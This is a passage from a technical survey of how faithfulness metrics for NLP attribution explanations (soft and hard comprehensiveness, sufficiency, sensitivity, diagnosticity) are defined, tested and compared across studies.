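Two draws from the same attribution zero different elements, so they can give different scores. Averaging the vectors before running the model can't replace averaging the scores over many draws, because the two methods can give different results. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 if the first element of the vector for "superb" is above 0.5, and 0.55 otherwise. In the average vector that element is 0.6, so Soft-NS would be 1. In individual draws the element is kept three times in four, so Soft-NS is 1 when it is kept and 0 when it is zeroed, which averages 0.75.

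Real vectors are longer, so the proportion of elements removed varies less. The standard BERT model has 768 numbers per token, so a token with a score of 0.75 keeps 576 of them on average, with a standard deviation of only 12. Which elements are kept still varies from draw to draw. Zhao and Aletras average their results over five training runs of each model but do not report how many draws they made per text. Anyone comparing two attributions with similar results would need to know how much those results change between draws.

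Papers also differ on whether the mask is drawn separately for each element of a word's vector or once for the whole word. *ReAGent* (2024) and *Noiser* (2025), which use the soft tests on text-generating models, give the element-by-element version. Huang and Chan write the mask as a single draw per word, so "superb" would survive intact three times in four and otherwise become all zeros. The average vector is the same, but each draw then removes randomly chosen words entirely, which the soft tests were supposed to avoid.

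Zhao and Aletras describe their method as a special case of dropout, a training technique that zeroes random elements so that a network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. Ordinary dropout compensates for the loss, usually by dividing the surviving elements by the probability of keeping them. Their formula doesn't do this, so the vectors shrink. The vector of a token with a score of 0.25 shrinks to about half its length, and its direction changes by about 60 degrees.

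Shrinking may be reasonable here, since an unimportant word is supposed to contribute less. But the model's confidence may fall either because the word's signal is weaker or because the random gaps have distorted it, and the metric doesn't separate these two effects. Multiplying each vector by its importance score would weaken the signal without distorting it, and the result would not vary between draws.

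### Are damaged vectors more familiar than missing words?

Zhao and Aletras list robustness to unfamiliar inputs among their contributions because their method avoids masking whole tokens. This is an inference, since they do not measure how familiar the damaged texts are to the model. Their evidence is that the soft tests score real attributions above random ones more often than the hard tests do, which could happen for other reasons.

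The inference is plausible when a vector loses only a few elements. BERT is trained with dropout, typically at a rate of 10%, but that doesn't expose it to vectors missing three quarters of their elements, and such a vector doesn't belong to any word in the vocabulary. Soft perturbation also affects more of the text. When a hard comprehensiveness test deletes the top 10% of tokens, the other 90% keep their ordinary vectors. The soft test damages every token whose score is above zero, so the input contains many more unusual tokens, though each may be less unusual than a gap.

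The normalisation brings back the problem in its most extreme form, because $N$ depends on how the model responds when every vector is zero. In Hase and colleagues' accuracy comparison, zero vectors did badly for BERT. A similar comparison could settle the question for soft perturbation. A researcher could perturb texts softly and by hard removal, using random scores and zeroing the same share of elements, and see which version the classifier labels more accurately.

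In early experiments, Zhao and Aletras tried three other soft perturbations. Two added normally distributed noise to each token's vector, in proportion to the vector itself. One of these multiplied the noise by the attribution score, and they tested it with seven variances from 0.005 to 2, separately for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The other used the score to set the noise's standard deviation. Noise with a mean of zero would not have shrunk the vectors on average. The third perturbation left the vectors intact and replaced the attention mask, which normally marks each token as visible or invisible, with the attribution scores, so that tokens could be partly visible.

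They report that zeroing elements worked better than noise or partial attention, and suggest that the alternatives may have been too sensitive to settings such as the standard deviation. They give no figures and do not name the measure they used. If it was whether real attributions scored better than random ones, they chose zeroing by the same test they later use to report its success, which would make that success somewhat less impressive.

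### The smallest noise that changes the answer

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, had already proposed a test that removes nothing. They add noise to the vectors of the rationale's tokens, leave all other tokens alone, and look for the smallest amount of noise that makes the model change its predicted label. If the model depends heavily on those tokens, a small change should be enough. For a rationale $r$ and a text with vectors $e(x)$ and predicted label $y$, the score is

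$$\epsilon_r = \min \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad f(e(x) + \delta) \neq y,$$

where $\delta$ is zero outside the rationale and $\lVert \delta \rVert$ is its overall size. They call this sensitivity, and lower is better.

Nobody can compute the exact minimum for a large network, so Yin and colleagues approximate it with an attack called projected gradient descent. The attack sets a maximum size for the noise and moves the vectors step by step in the direction that lowers the model's confidence fastest, pulling them back whenever the noise exceeds the limit. A binary search lowers the limit if the attack succeeds and raises it if the attack fails. Yin and colleagues repeat this for rationales of 10% to 50% of the text and take the area under the resulting curve. Each attack takes 100 steps, so the test is far slower than either soft test, and it still requires choosing rationale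 lengths.

The noise is adversarial, meaning it is the worst possible change, whereas the soft tests zero elements at random. Removal tests measure what happens to the prediction when a word is absent, while sensitivity measures what happens when the word is different. Yin and colleagues give the example of a positive review that contains "hate". Removing "hate" hardly affects the prediction, so the word is unimportant by comprehensiveness. But changing it to something more negative might flip the prediction, so it is important by sensitivity. Sensitivity is useful for finding a model's weak points, but a word that could change the prediction if altered did not necessarily contribute to it.

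The two kinds of test often favour different attributions. The table shows results for two of the six combinations of model and dataset. VaPGD, which Yin and colleagues designed with sensitivity in mind, runs a similar attack on the whole sentence and scores each token by how far its vector moves.

| Attribution | BERT, SST-2: comprehensiveness | BERT, SST-2: sensitivity | BiLSTM, Yelp: comprehensiveness | BiLSTM, Yelp: sensitivity |
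|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.562 | 0.626 | 0.378 | 12.504 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.498 | 0.655 | 0.750 | 11.725 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.420 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 12.394 |
| Gradients | 0.371 | 0.546 | 0.139 | 9.438 |
| VaPGD | 0.373 | 0.542 | 0.166 | 8.943 |
| Random | 0.202 | 0.853 | 0.035 | 14.242 |

On Yelp, integrated gradients has the highest comprehensiveness, but its sensitivity score is much closer to random than to VaPGD. VaPGD has the best sensitivity and one of the lowest comprehensiveness scores. Part of this disagreement probably arises because VaPGD and the sensitivity test both follow gradients to attack the word vectors. Sensitivity scores also depend on the scale of those vectors, so the BiLSTM's higher scores don't mean that its explanations are worse.

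Yin and colleagues tested the complaint that comprehensiveness treats all tokens in a rationale alike. For 50 film-review sentences, they took the four top-ranked words and swapped them for random other words from the sentence, starting with the least important. If the words differ in importance, the early swaps should change the score a little and the last ones a lot. Comprehensiveness changed in roughly equal steps, while sensitivity followed the ranking more closely. However, the four words came from LIME in the comprehensiveness test and from VaPGD in the sensitivity test. LIME's four words may have mattered about equally to the classifier, in which case the equal steps were accurate. Zhao and Aletras criticise sensitivity, like the hard tests, for perturbing the rationale as a single block.

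Unlike Zhao and Aletras, Yin and colleagues measured how much their test disturbs the model, but only for a parser, which works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In "I saw a cat with a telescope", the parser must attach "with" to either "saw" or "cat". Deleting words can break up the rest of the structure, which makes it hard to tell why that one attachment changed. They compared the parser's output before and after each test for four attribution methods. The similarity was 0.79 to 0.82 for comprehensiveness and 0.95 or 0.96 for sensitivity, so the small noise used in the sensitivity test disturbed the output much less than deletion did. This doesn't prove that the noisy vectors resemble the parser's training data, since an attack selects them for their unusual effect.

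### Hard and soft scores side by side

Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, used both kinds of test to check whether explanations are equally faithful for texts about men and about women. They applied six attribution methods to five models with up to about 355 million parameters, and trained each model five times per dataset. For each run, they checked whether scores differed significantly between the male and female texts.

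In the GECO dataset, which comes in two versions, the model identifies the gender in sentences such as "She takes her to a hospital". In Stereotypes, it recognises whether a sentence expresses a common stereotype. In COMPAS, it predicts from short descriptions of criminal defendants whether they will reoffend. The table gives the share of runs with a significant gender difference; the hard figure for GECO comes from adding up the paper's counts.

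| Dataset | Hard tests | Soft tests |
|---|---|---|
| GECO, both versions | About 87% | Over 95% |
| COMPAS | 63% | Under 40% |
| Stereotypes | 71.5% | Under 20% |

The tests largely agree on GECO, where gender is the label, and disagree on the other two datasets. When LIME was applied to TinyBERT (a small version of BERT) on the Stereotypes dataset, both hard tests found a difference in all five runs, but neither soft test found one in any run.

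Dhaini and colleagues conclude that soft removal can help reduce disparities in faithfulness when gender is not itself the label. But the hard and soft tests scored the same explanations, so switching tests can't have made them fairer. The differences under the hard test may come from how the model handles deleted words, or the soft test may fail to detect real differences. A test that barely responds to any of the texts would also show few differences between men and women. The study was not designed to compare the metrics, and without known correct explanations for these models, it can't show which is right.

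The soft scores also leave some doubt about which gender had the better explanations. Dhaini and colleagues define soft sufficiency as 1 minus the fall in the model's output, so higher is better, but elsewhere they list it as a score where lower is better. On GECO, they found higher soft sufficiency for male sentences and higher soft comprehensiveness for female ones. If lower sufficiency is better, the explanations for female sentences were more faithful on both tests. If they used the printed formula, the explanations for male sentences were more faithful on sufficiency and those for female sentences on comprehensiveness.

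## Testing the tests against random attributions and known answers

Hard and soft tests can disagree about the same explanations, as they did on the texts about men and women, so researchers need a way to judge the tests. The correct explanation is usually unknown, so they can't check a test's results against it. Chan and colleagues instead paired real attributions with random scores for the same text. They assumed that the real attribution was more faithful and measured the share of pairs in which each metric gave it the better score. They call this share the metric's diagnosticity.

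### Diagnosticity

For a metric $F$ and two explanations $u$ and $v$ of the same prediction, diagnosticity is

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v),$$

where $u \succ v$ means that $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that $F$ gives $u$ the better score. Nobody can confirm the condition $u \succ v$ for a particular pair, so Chan and colleagues let the presumption be wrong with a small probability $\varepsilon$. The measured share is then

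$$(1-\varepsilon)\,D(F) + \varepsilon E,$$

where $E$ is how often the metric gives the real attribution the better score when it is not in fact more faithful. Both $D(F)$ and $E$ lie between 0 and 1, so the measured share is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. If the presumption fails in one pair out of ten, the error is at most ten percentage points.

The bound doesn't help estimate $\varepsilon$. Chan and colleagues argue that $\varepsilon$ must be small because real methods compute their scores from the model's behaviour, while random scores don't depend on it. The bound also covers only pairs that the presumption puts in the wrong order. A metric might easily distinguish real attributions from random ones but not good attributions from mediocre ones.

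The 2022 study used two sets of film reviews (SST and IMDB) and AG News, with a BERT classifier and a small convolutional network (CNN) for each. It compared 8,000 pairs for every combination of dataset and model. The real attribution in each pair came from a randomly picked method: LIME, leave-one-out, one of two versions of gradients, or one of two versions of integrated gradients. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

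| Metric | What it records | BERT | CNN | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Fall in probability without the top words | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | Fall in probability with only the top words | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | Correlation of scores with the probability as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Fraction of tokens | Share of words to remove before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
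| Correlation | Correlation of scores with the probability as words are removed | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Single-word flip | Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Monotonicity does almost as well as sufficiency, so the main argument against it is how much computation it needs: 193 model runs for an average IMDB review.

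The 8.1% for single-word flips is far below 50% mostly because of ties. Removing one word rarely changes the label, so both explanations usually score 0, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. Suppose the real attribution scores higher in 8% of pairs, the random one scores higher in 1%, and the other 91% are ties. Diagnosticity is then 8%, even though the real attribution scored higher in eight of every nine pairs that weren't tied. If a share $t$ of the pairs are ties, guessing on the rest scores $(1-t)/2$, which is 50% only when there are no ties.

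### Lower scores for the same tests

Zhao and Aletras used diagnosticity to compare their soft tests with the hard ones in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*. They tested every combination of text and attribution method instead of a sample, and got much lower results:

| Test | SST | Evidence Inference | AG News | MultiRC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
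| Hard comprehensiveness | 0.409 | 0.315 | 0.416 | 0.434 | 0.394 |
| Soft comprehensiveness | 0.431 | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.406 | 0.529 |
| Hard sufficiency | 0.384 | 0.344 | 0.385 | 0.282 | 0.349 |
| Soft sufficiency | 0.467 | 0.560 | 0.294 | 0.527 | 0.462 |

The soft tests score higher than the hard ones on average, but they stay close to 0.5, the score expected from a coin toss if there are no ties. The exceptions are soft comprehensiveness on MultiRC and soft sufficiency on AG News, which score lower than their hard versions. The paper's text swaps these two exceptions. The soft version scores higher in 28 of the 40 combinations of dataset, attribution method and test, lower in 11 and the same in one.

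Hard comprehensiveness scored 76.7% in Chan and colleagues' study but 0.394 in the other, and the reason is unclear. The choice of datasets doesn't explain most of the gap, which is nearly as wide on the two datasets that both studies used. With BERT, comprehensiveness scored 75.4% on SST and 74.2% on AG News in the first study, against 0.409 and 0.416 in the second.

The choice of attribution methods can't fully explain the difference in results either. About a third of Chan and colleagues' pairs used LIME or leave-one-out, which, like the test, compute their scores by removing words. Zhao and Aletras used attention, attention scaled by its gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, none of which removes words. But even if LIME and leave-one-out had beaten the random scores every time, the gradient methods would still have had to beat them in about 65% of their own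 pairs for the average to reach 76.7%.

The scoring rule is the most likely remaining cause. Zhao and Aletras score a rise in the model's confidence as zero, while Chan and colleagues keep the negative value. Under Zhao and Aletras's rule, two explanations tie if neither removal lowers the probability at any of the five rationale lengths. They may also tie, or have no valid score, when the model is at least as confident on an all-zero input as on the real text. Dividing by the null difference cannot reverse the order of two explanations of the same text, because both are divided by the same value.

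This is conjecture, because Zhao and Aletras don't report how many pairs tied. If hard comprehensiveness was right in 76.7% of the pairs it decided, about half of all pairs would have to tie to bring its diagnosticity down to 0.394.

Zhao and Aletras instead suggest that repeated tokens are the cause. In one medical abstract, the top fifth of tokens according to DeepLIFT repeats the drug name "aliskiren" and words such as "from" and "in", while the random rationale is more varied. Hard comprehensiveness is 0.813 for DeepLIFT and 0.853 for the random rationale. Repetition may well matter in texts of several hundred tokens, but it is less likely to matter in SST, where sentences average 18 tokens.

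Ties would also change what the improvement means. Suppose the hard test ties in 40% of pairs and is right in 66% of the rest, which gives a diagnosticity of just under 0.40. A soft test that never ties and is right 53% of the time would score higher, even though the hard test is right more often when it doesn't tie. Reporting wins, losses and ties separately would show whether ties explain the improvement.

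The detailed results are another reason for caution. On AG News, soft comprehensiveness has a diagnosticity between 0.640 and 0.658 for all five attribution methods, while the hard test ranges from 0.314 to 0.512. If the soft test responded mainly to which words an attribution picks out, methods that pick different words should not beat random scores about equally often. The test may respond more to something the five methods share, perhaps how their scores are distributed, than to how they rank the words.

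### Whether real attributions are more faithful than random ones

Diagnosticity assumes that real attributions are more faithful than random ones, and part of the evidence for this assumption is circular. Comprehensiveness with a one-word rationale equals that word's leave-one-out score, so leave-one-out can't score lower than random attributions on that test, whatever "faithful" means. This is a simple case of what Zhou and Shah call solvability in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*.

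Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, advise researchers to stop pursuing better results on unreliable evaluations. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, cite them as arguing that removal tests mainly measure how similar the metric is to the explanation method.

The presumption also seems to fail for some larger models. Basu and Chakraborty compared attributions with random sets of tokens, using deletion on English texts. The attributions did worse than random in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method. Gradients accounted for 14 of the 18, often because they gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. On e-SNLI, gradients for GPT-2 beat only 29.5% of the random sets. Because these results come from a removal test, either the gradients were unfaithful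 or the test misjudged them. Diagnosticity can't resolve this, because using it means presuming that the gradients were better than the random sets.

Beating random scores is also a weak test. Hsia and colleagues' word-frequency method, which uses only the predicted label and the training texts, would probably pass it on film reviews without showing how a particular model works. But the comparison does catch explanations that a raw score would pass. Basu and Chakraborty applied both tests to the written reasoning of ten large models, removing whole steps instead of words. An explanation passed the first test if its raw comprehensiveness was above 0.5, and the second if it beat at least 55% of random selections. The tests disagreed in 53 cases, and in 49 of them only the raw score gave a pass. For one 70-billion-parameter Llama model on common-sense questions, comprehensiveness was 0.95, but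 the chosen steps beat only 19% of random selections, because removing almost any steps would have damaged the output.

### Planted shortcuts

A researcher who decides what a model relies on doesn't need the presumption. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added invented tokens to SST-2, to IMDB and to a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

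- **Single token.** One invented token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context.** Those tokens determine the label only if a third invented token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens appear, and their order determines the label.

The altered examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also put just one of the two tokens into ordinary texts without changing the label, so that neither token was informative alone. To check that the models had learned the rule, they tested them on texts whose labels followed the shortcut. BERT and LSTM classifiers trained on the mixed data averaged over 99.9% accuracy, while the same architectures trained on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in those texts revealed the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points.

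An attribution should therefore rank the planted tokens highest. The table shows the planted tokens' share of the top-ranked tokens on SST-2 for the single token, token in context and ordered pair, in that order.

| Attribution | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, length of the vector | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.95, 0.50, 0.51 |
| Gradients, mean of the vector | 0.41, 0.44, 0.42 | 0.28, 0.23, 0.28 |
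| Gradient times input | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 1.00, 0.76, 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71, 0.58, 0.71 | 1.00, 0.87, 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98, 0.88, 0.77 | 1.00, 0.84, 0.85 |

(Integrated gradients used a mask token as its reference for BERT and an unknown-word token for the LSTM.)

A random ranking of a 20-token text would put a single planted token first about 5% of the time, so every method here beats random scores. That supports Chan and colleagues' presumption, at least for simple shortcuts, but it also shows that the presumption is weak. The methods in the first two rows start from the same gradients and differ only in how they turn a vector into one number, but for BERT one finds nearly every planted token and the other misses more than half. Chan and colleagues counted both as "relatively faithful".

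Bastings and colleagues tested attribution methods, but their models could also be used to test comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Each altered review keeps its original wording but gets its label at random, so the wording agrees with the planted token about half the time. When the two agree, the classifier can make the same prediction from the wording after the token is deleted. Comprehensiveness would then be near 0 even for the correct explanation, as in the either-word model. Bastings and colleagues also ran a version in which the planted token always contradicts the original label, and the attributions did about as well. That version would be better for testing comprehensiveness, because deleting the token should reverse the prediction.

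### Two models that agree for different reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, test metrics for written explanations by editing facts stored in a language model, so that the faithful explanation is known. They call this method Causal Diagnosticity. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they edit one copy of the model to make her a researcher and another to make her a lawyer. Both copies should answer no, but "she is a researcher" is a faithful explanation only for the first. A good metric should give that explanation a better score than "she is a lawyer" for the first copy. Both explanations are fluent and on topic, so this comparison is harder than one with random scores.

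They tested seven metrics on Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion), with questions about facts, analogies, object counting and multi-step reasoning. The edits were mostly statements added to the prompt. Several of the metrics measure how the model's answer changes when its written reasoning is damaged, which resembles comprehensiveness. No metric scored statistically significantly above 0.50 on every task with both models. Replacing the reasoning with dots scored 0.824 for Qwen on facts but 0.280 for Gemma. Paraphrasing the reasoning was the most reliable, scoring between 0.509 and 0.609 in all eight cases, but only five of those scores were significantly above 0.50.

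The experiment also shows how much ties can lower a score. The dots test scored 0.008 on facts when it recorded only whether Qwen's answer changed, but 0.824 when it recorded the change in probability. Metrics with only two possible outcomes tie so often that their low scores are weak evidence that they are wrong when they don't tie.

The known answer is reliable only if the edit worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. It nearly always did for facts, but less than half the time for analogies, so one metric's score of 0.898 on Gemma's analogies is hard to interpret.

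The design could be adapted to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. A researcher could train two classifiers to rely on different planted tokens, give them a text containing both tokens, and check whether each test, when run on one classifier, rates that classifier's attribution as more faithful than the other's.

### Explanations before and after an attack

Manna and Sett look for small changes to a text that make the model change its prediction. Since the model now reaches a different answer, they argue, its reasoning must have changed, and a faithful attribution should change too. They call this adversarial sensitivity. With $\tau$ for a rank correlation between the attributions before and after the change, the score is

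$$d = 1 - \frac{\tau + 1}{2},$$

which is 0 if the ranking stays the same and 1 if it reverses. Higher is better. They made the changes in three ways: by swapping words for near-synonyms, by altering characters, and by replacing details such as names, places and numbers. They kept an altered text only if the model gave its new prediction a probability of at least 70%.

They tested six attribution methods on BERT and DistilBERT with three datasets. These are the results for BERT on SST-2, next to ERASER's two scores:

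| Attribution | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Synonyms | Characters | Names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Gradients | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Gradient × input | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

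SHAP, like LIME, computes its scores from altered copies of the text. Manna and Sett stress that adversarial sensitivity ranks methods differently from ERASER's tests. When they combined the scores into one ranking for each approach, no method held the same place in both. Still, the two rankings put 11 of the 15 pairs of methods in the same order. The main disagreement is over plain gradients, which rank fourth on ERASER's tests and last on adversarial sensitivity.

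That result may have little to do with faithfulness. With two classes, evidence for one is evidence against the other. Suppose a signed attribution gives three words 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1. If a tiny change to the text changes the prediction, the method now explains the opposite class and may give −0.5, −0.3 and 0.1, which reverses the ranking. An attribution that records only the size of each effect gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 both times and scores 0. If the plain gradients were unsigned, as is common, this would explain their low scores. It would also fit the results for AG News, which has four classes. LIME's scores drop there to between 0.54 and 0.68, and those of plain gradients rise to between 0.14 and 0.34.

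Manna and Sett present passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, so an attribution that fails is unfaithful, but one that passes isn't always faithful. However, a faithful attribution might also fail. If a classifier relies on a single adjective and reverses its prediction when someone replaces that adjective, an accurate attribution would rank the adjective first both times and leave the other words in the same order.

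### Models trained on random labels

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tried the opposite of a planted shortcut by training classifiers on data in which no token predicted the label. Each text was a random sequence of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with a random label. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT, with ten random seeds on each of three such datasets. As intended, the models did no better than chance.

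Over many texts, an unbiased attribution method should rank each position first equally often. Kamp and colleagues measured how far methods depart from this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For BERT on sequences of full stops and commas, the distance was 0.53 for plain gradients and 0.11 for integrated gradients. On a dataset of varied punctuation marks, it was 0.44 and 0.23 respectively. Chance variation between texts could not explain these patterns.

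Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not detect the difference. On the punctuation dataset, comprehensiveness was between 0.00 and 0.01 for all six attribution methods and both models, and sufficiency was between −0.07 and 0.00. Plain gradients, which had the strongest position bias of any method for BERT, scored 0.00 on both. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the two tests can't detect this kind of bias in a model that has failed to learn its task.

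It isn't clear that the tests should have detected it. If a model relies on no word in particular, no ranking of the words is correct, and a comprehensiveness near 0 is accurate because removing the top word does nothing. The calculation may also be flawed. Kamp and colleagues describe the scores as changes in the probability of the true label. With two random labels, any shift in the model's output raises that probability about as often as it lowers it, so the average would be close to 0 for every explanation, even if each removal changed the output greatly. The sufficiency of −0.07 is further from 0 than such cancelling would normally leave it, so the researchers may have measured the probability of the predicted class instead.

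Kamp and colleagues suggest using near-zero scores to confirm that the model hasn't picked up an accidental cue. Comprehensiveness suits this purpose better than sufficiency, because a perfect rationale for a working model also gets a sufficiency of 0.

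## Soft tests for text-generating models and the amount of input kept

A classifier picks one answer from a short list, so both tests can track the probability of that answer. A large language model generates its answer one token at a time from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Each generated token can have its own attribution over the prompt and the tokens before it. The model can also word the same answer differently. If it answers "Tokyo" to the full prompt and "It's Tokyo" to a shortened one, the probability of "Tokyo" as the first word has fallen sharply, but the answer is the same.

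The simplest way to avoid this is to ask only questions with a fixed set of answers. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) did this in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, which studies how removing attention layers affects a model's explanations. They computed ERASER's hard scores for five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using LIME and a version of SHAP to rank the tokens. Removing layers often made the scores worse, sometimes without changing accuracy. But this produces a different model, and Edin and colleagues had shown that unnormalised scores can mislead when compared across models. The attributions also covered the instructions, so removing the top-ranked tokens could delete part of the question along with the evidence.

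### Comparing next-word distributions

In *ReAGent*, Zhao and Shan adapted the soft tests to text generation. They first treated the generated token as the class and measured how far its probability fell. The probability often fell almost to zero in both tests, whether the damaged text kept the important words or lost them.

They decided to compare the model's whole distribution over the next token before and after the damage, using the Hellinger distance. For a vocabulary of $v$ tokens with probabilities $p_i$ on the intact text and $p'_i$ on the damaged text, it is

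$$H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{v}\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{p'_i}\right)^2}.$$

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. Write $H_S$ for the distance after the sufficiency test has damaged the text, $H_C$ for the distance after the comprehensiveness test, and $H_0$ for the distance when every vector is zero. The scores are

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\, H_0 - H_S)}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_C}{H_0},$$

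and higher is better for both.

Suppose a model knows only two words, "Tokyo" and "Kyoto", and has to complete a sentence about the capital of Japan (the probabilities are invented):

| Input | Tokyo | Kyoto | Distance from the intact prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact text | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Sufficiency draw | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| Comprehensiveness draw | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.255 |
| All zeros | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.325 |

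Soft-NS is (0.325 − 0.100) / 0.325, or about 0.69, and Soft-NC is 0.255 / 0.325, or about 0.79. The classifier version, which uses only the fall in the probability of "Tokyo", would give 0.75 for both.

The Hellinger distance has no sign, so a rise in confidence increases Soft-NC just as a fall does. If the comprehensiveness draw had made the model *more* certain of "Tokyo", at 0.99, Soft-NC would be 0.48, while the classifier version would be 0. If the draw had reversed the prediction to 0.20 and 0.80, Soft-NC would be 1.67, because the prediction would have moved further than it does with no input. With a real vocabulary, the distance also grows when probability moves between words that the model didn't choose. Soft-NC measures influence on the probabilities of all possible next words, but a user who asks why the model wrote "Tokyo" usually wants to know about that word alone.

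For longer outputs, Zhao and Shan compute both scores at every fifth generated token and average them. A researcher could instead use the probability of the whole response, as Shilpika and colleagues do for their attribution scores. This is the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a response probability of 0.36. The product shrinks quickly as the response gets longer, so comparisons need logarithms. It also falls when the model merely shifts probability to a different wording.

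Zhao and Shan tested eight attribution methods, including their own, ReAGent, on six GPT and OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. ReAGent repeatedly replaces random tokens with words that RoBERTa predicts and records how the output changes. They report each result as the logarithm of the ratio between the method's score and the score of random attributions, so 0 means no better than random. In one dataset, LongRA, a prompt mentions landing in Japan, continues with an irrelevant sentence, and ends with "I was staying in the capital," so that the model will output "Tokyo". ReAGent's average Soft-NC on LongRA was 5.402, compared with 1.865 for integrated gradients and −0.28 for attention.

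LongRA also has a partly known answer, since a good rationale should include "Japan" and leave out the irrelevant sentence. For a GPT-2 model with 354 million parameters, Zhao and Shan took equally long rationales from each method. ReAGent's rationales included the right word in 93.0% of cases and left out the irrelevant sentence in 71.0%. Attention did about as well, with 93.6% and 70.7%. But on the same model and dataset, ReAGent's Soft-NC score was 4.009 and attention's was −0.226. If the logarithm is natural, ReAGent scored about 55 times as high as random attributions, and attention scored slightly lower than random. Since the two methods found the right word about equally often, much of the gap probably comes from how large their attribution scores are.

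### Removing whole sentences

Another approach is to have the model write a new text and compare it with the original. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, keep or remove whole sentences, so the model never reads fragments. They give it a list of facts about a person, ask for a biography, and choose one sentence of the biography as the target. They then prompt the model again, with only the facts that an attribution selected to test sufficiency, and with only the other facts to test comprehensiveness. Both scores measure how much of the target's content remains in the new text, so a good attribution has high sufficiency and *low* comprehensiveness, the reverse of ERASER.

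Suppose the target is "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", and the attribution correctly selects the fact about her birthplace. A model that learned about Curie in training may still write that she was born in Warsaw after that fact is removed from the prompt. The attribution then scores poorly on comprehensiveness, even if the model originally copied the birthplace from the prompt. The model's memory is a second source for the same answer, like the second word in the either-word model.

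Rezaee and colleagues offer memory as the reason why removing the selected facts never lowered the score very far. That was clearest when they measured entailment, using a separate model that judges whether the new biography implies the target sentence. They also measured the target sentence's likelihood, rescaled so that an empty prompt scores 0 and the full prompt scores 1. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

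| How the facts were selected | Entailment, only these facts | Entailment, without them | Likelihood, only these facts | Likelihood, without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording similar to the target | 0.602 | 0.542 | 0.922 | 0.197 |
| LIME | 0.659 | 0.529 | 0.830 | 0.409 |
| The researchers' own method | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.658 | 0.534 |
| At random | 0.408 | 0.652 | 0.420 | 0.600 |

Memory is probably only part of the explanation. Removing the facts with similar wording took away about 80% of what the prompt had added to the target's likelihood, but entailment stayed at 0.542. The judging model's possible verdicts are implied, contradicted and neutral. Rezaee and colleagues discard the neutral verdict, so a biography that never mentions the birthplace is still scored on a scale from contradicting the target to implying it.

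The results for Gemma 2 make this more likely. The researchers selected every sentence with a positive attribution score, and attention weights are almost never exactly zero, so both attention-based methods probably selected all the facts. Removing those facts for the comprehensiveness test would leave an empty list. Yet the entailment score was 0.859 for both methods, compared with 0.572 after removing only the facts that the researchers' own method selected. A model probably couldn't recall a person's life from no facts unless the instructions also named the person.

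### Larger scores keep and remove more

An attribution that selects every sentence will look sufficient whether or not it identifies the right ones. Soft tests have no cut-off and might seem to avoid this problem, but Huang and Chan point out that they have a version of it. In the soft sufficiency test, a token's score is the probability of keeping it, so the expected share of the input that the test keeps is the average score,

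$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i,$$

for $m$ tokens with scores $s_i$. In the comprehensiveness test, the same average is the share that the test removes. An attribution with larger scores therefore keeps more text when keeping text helps and removes more when removing it helps, so it tends to do better on both tests.

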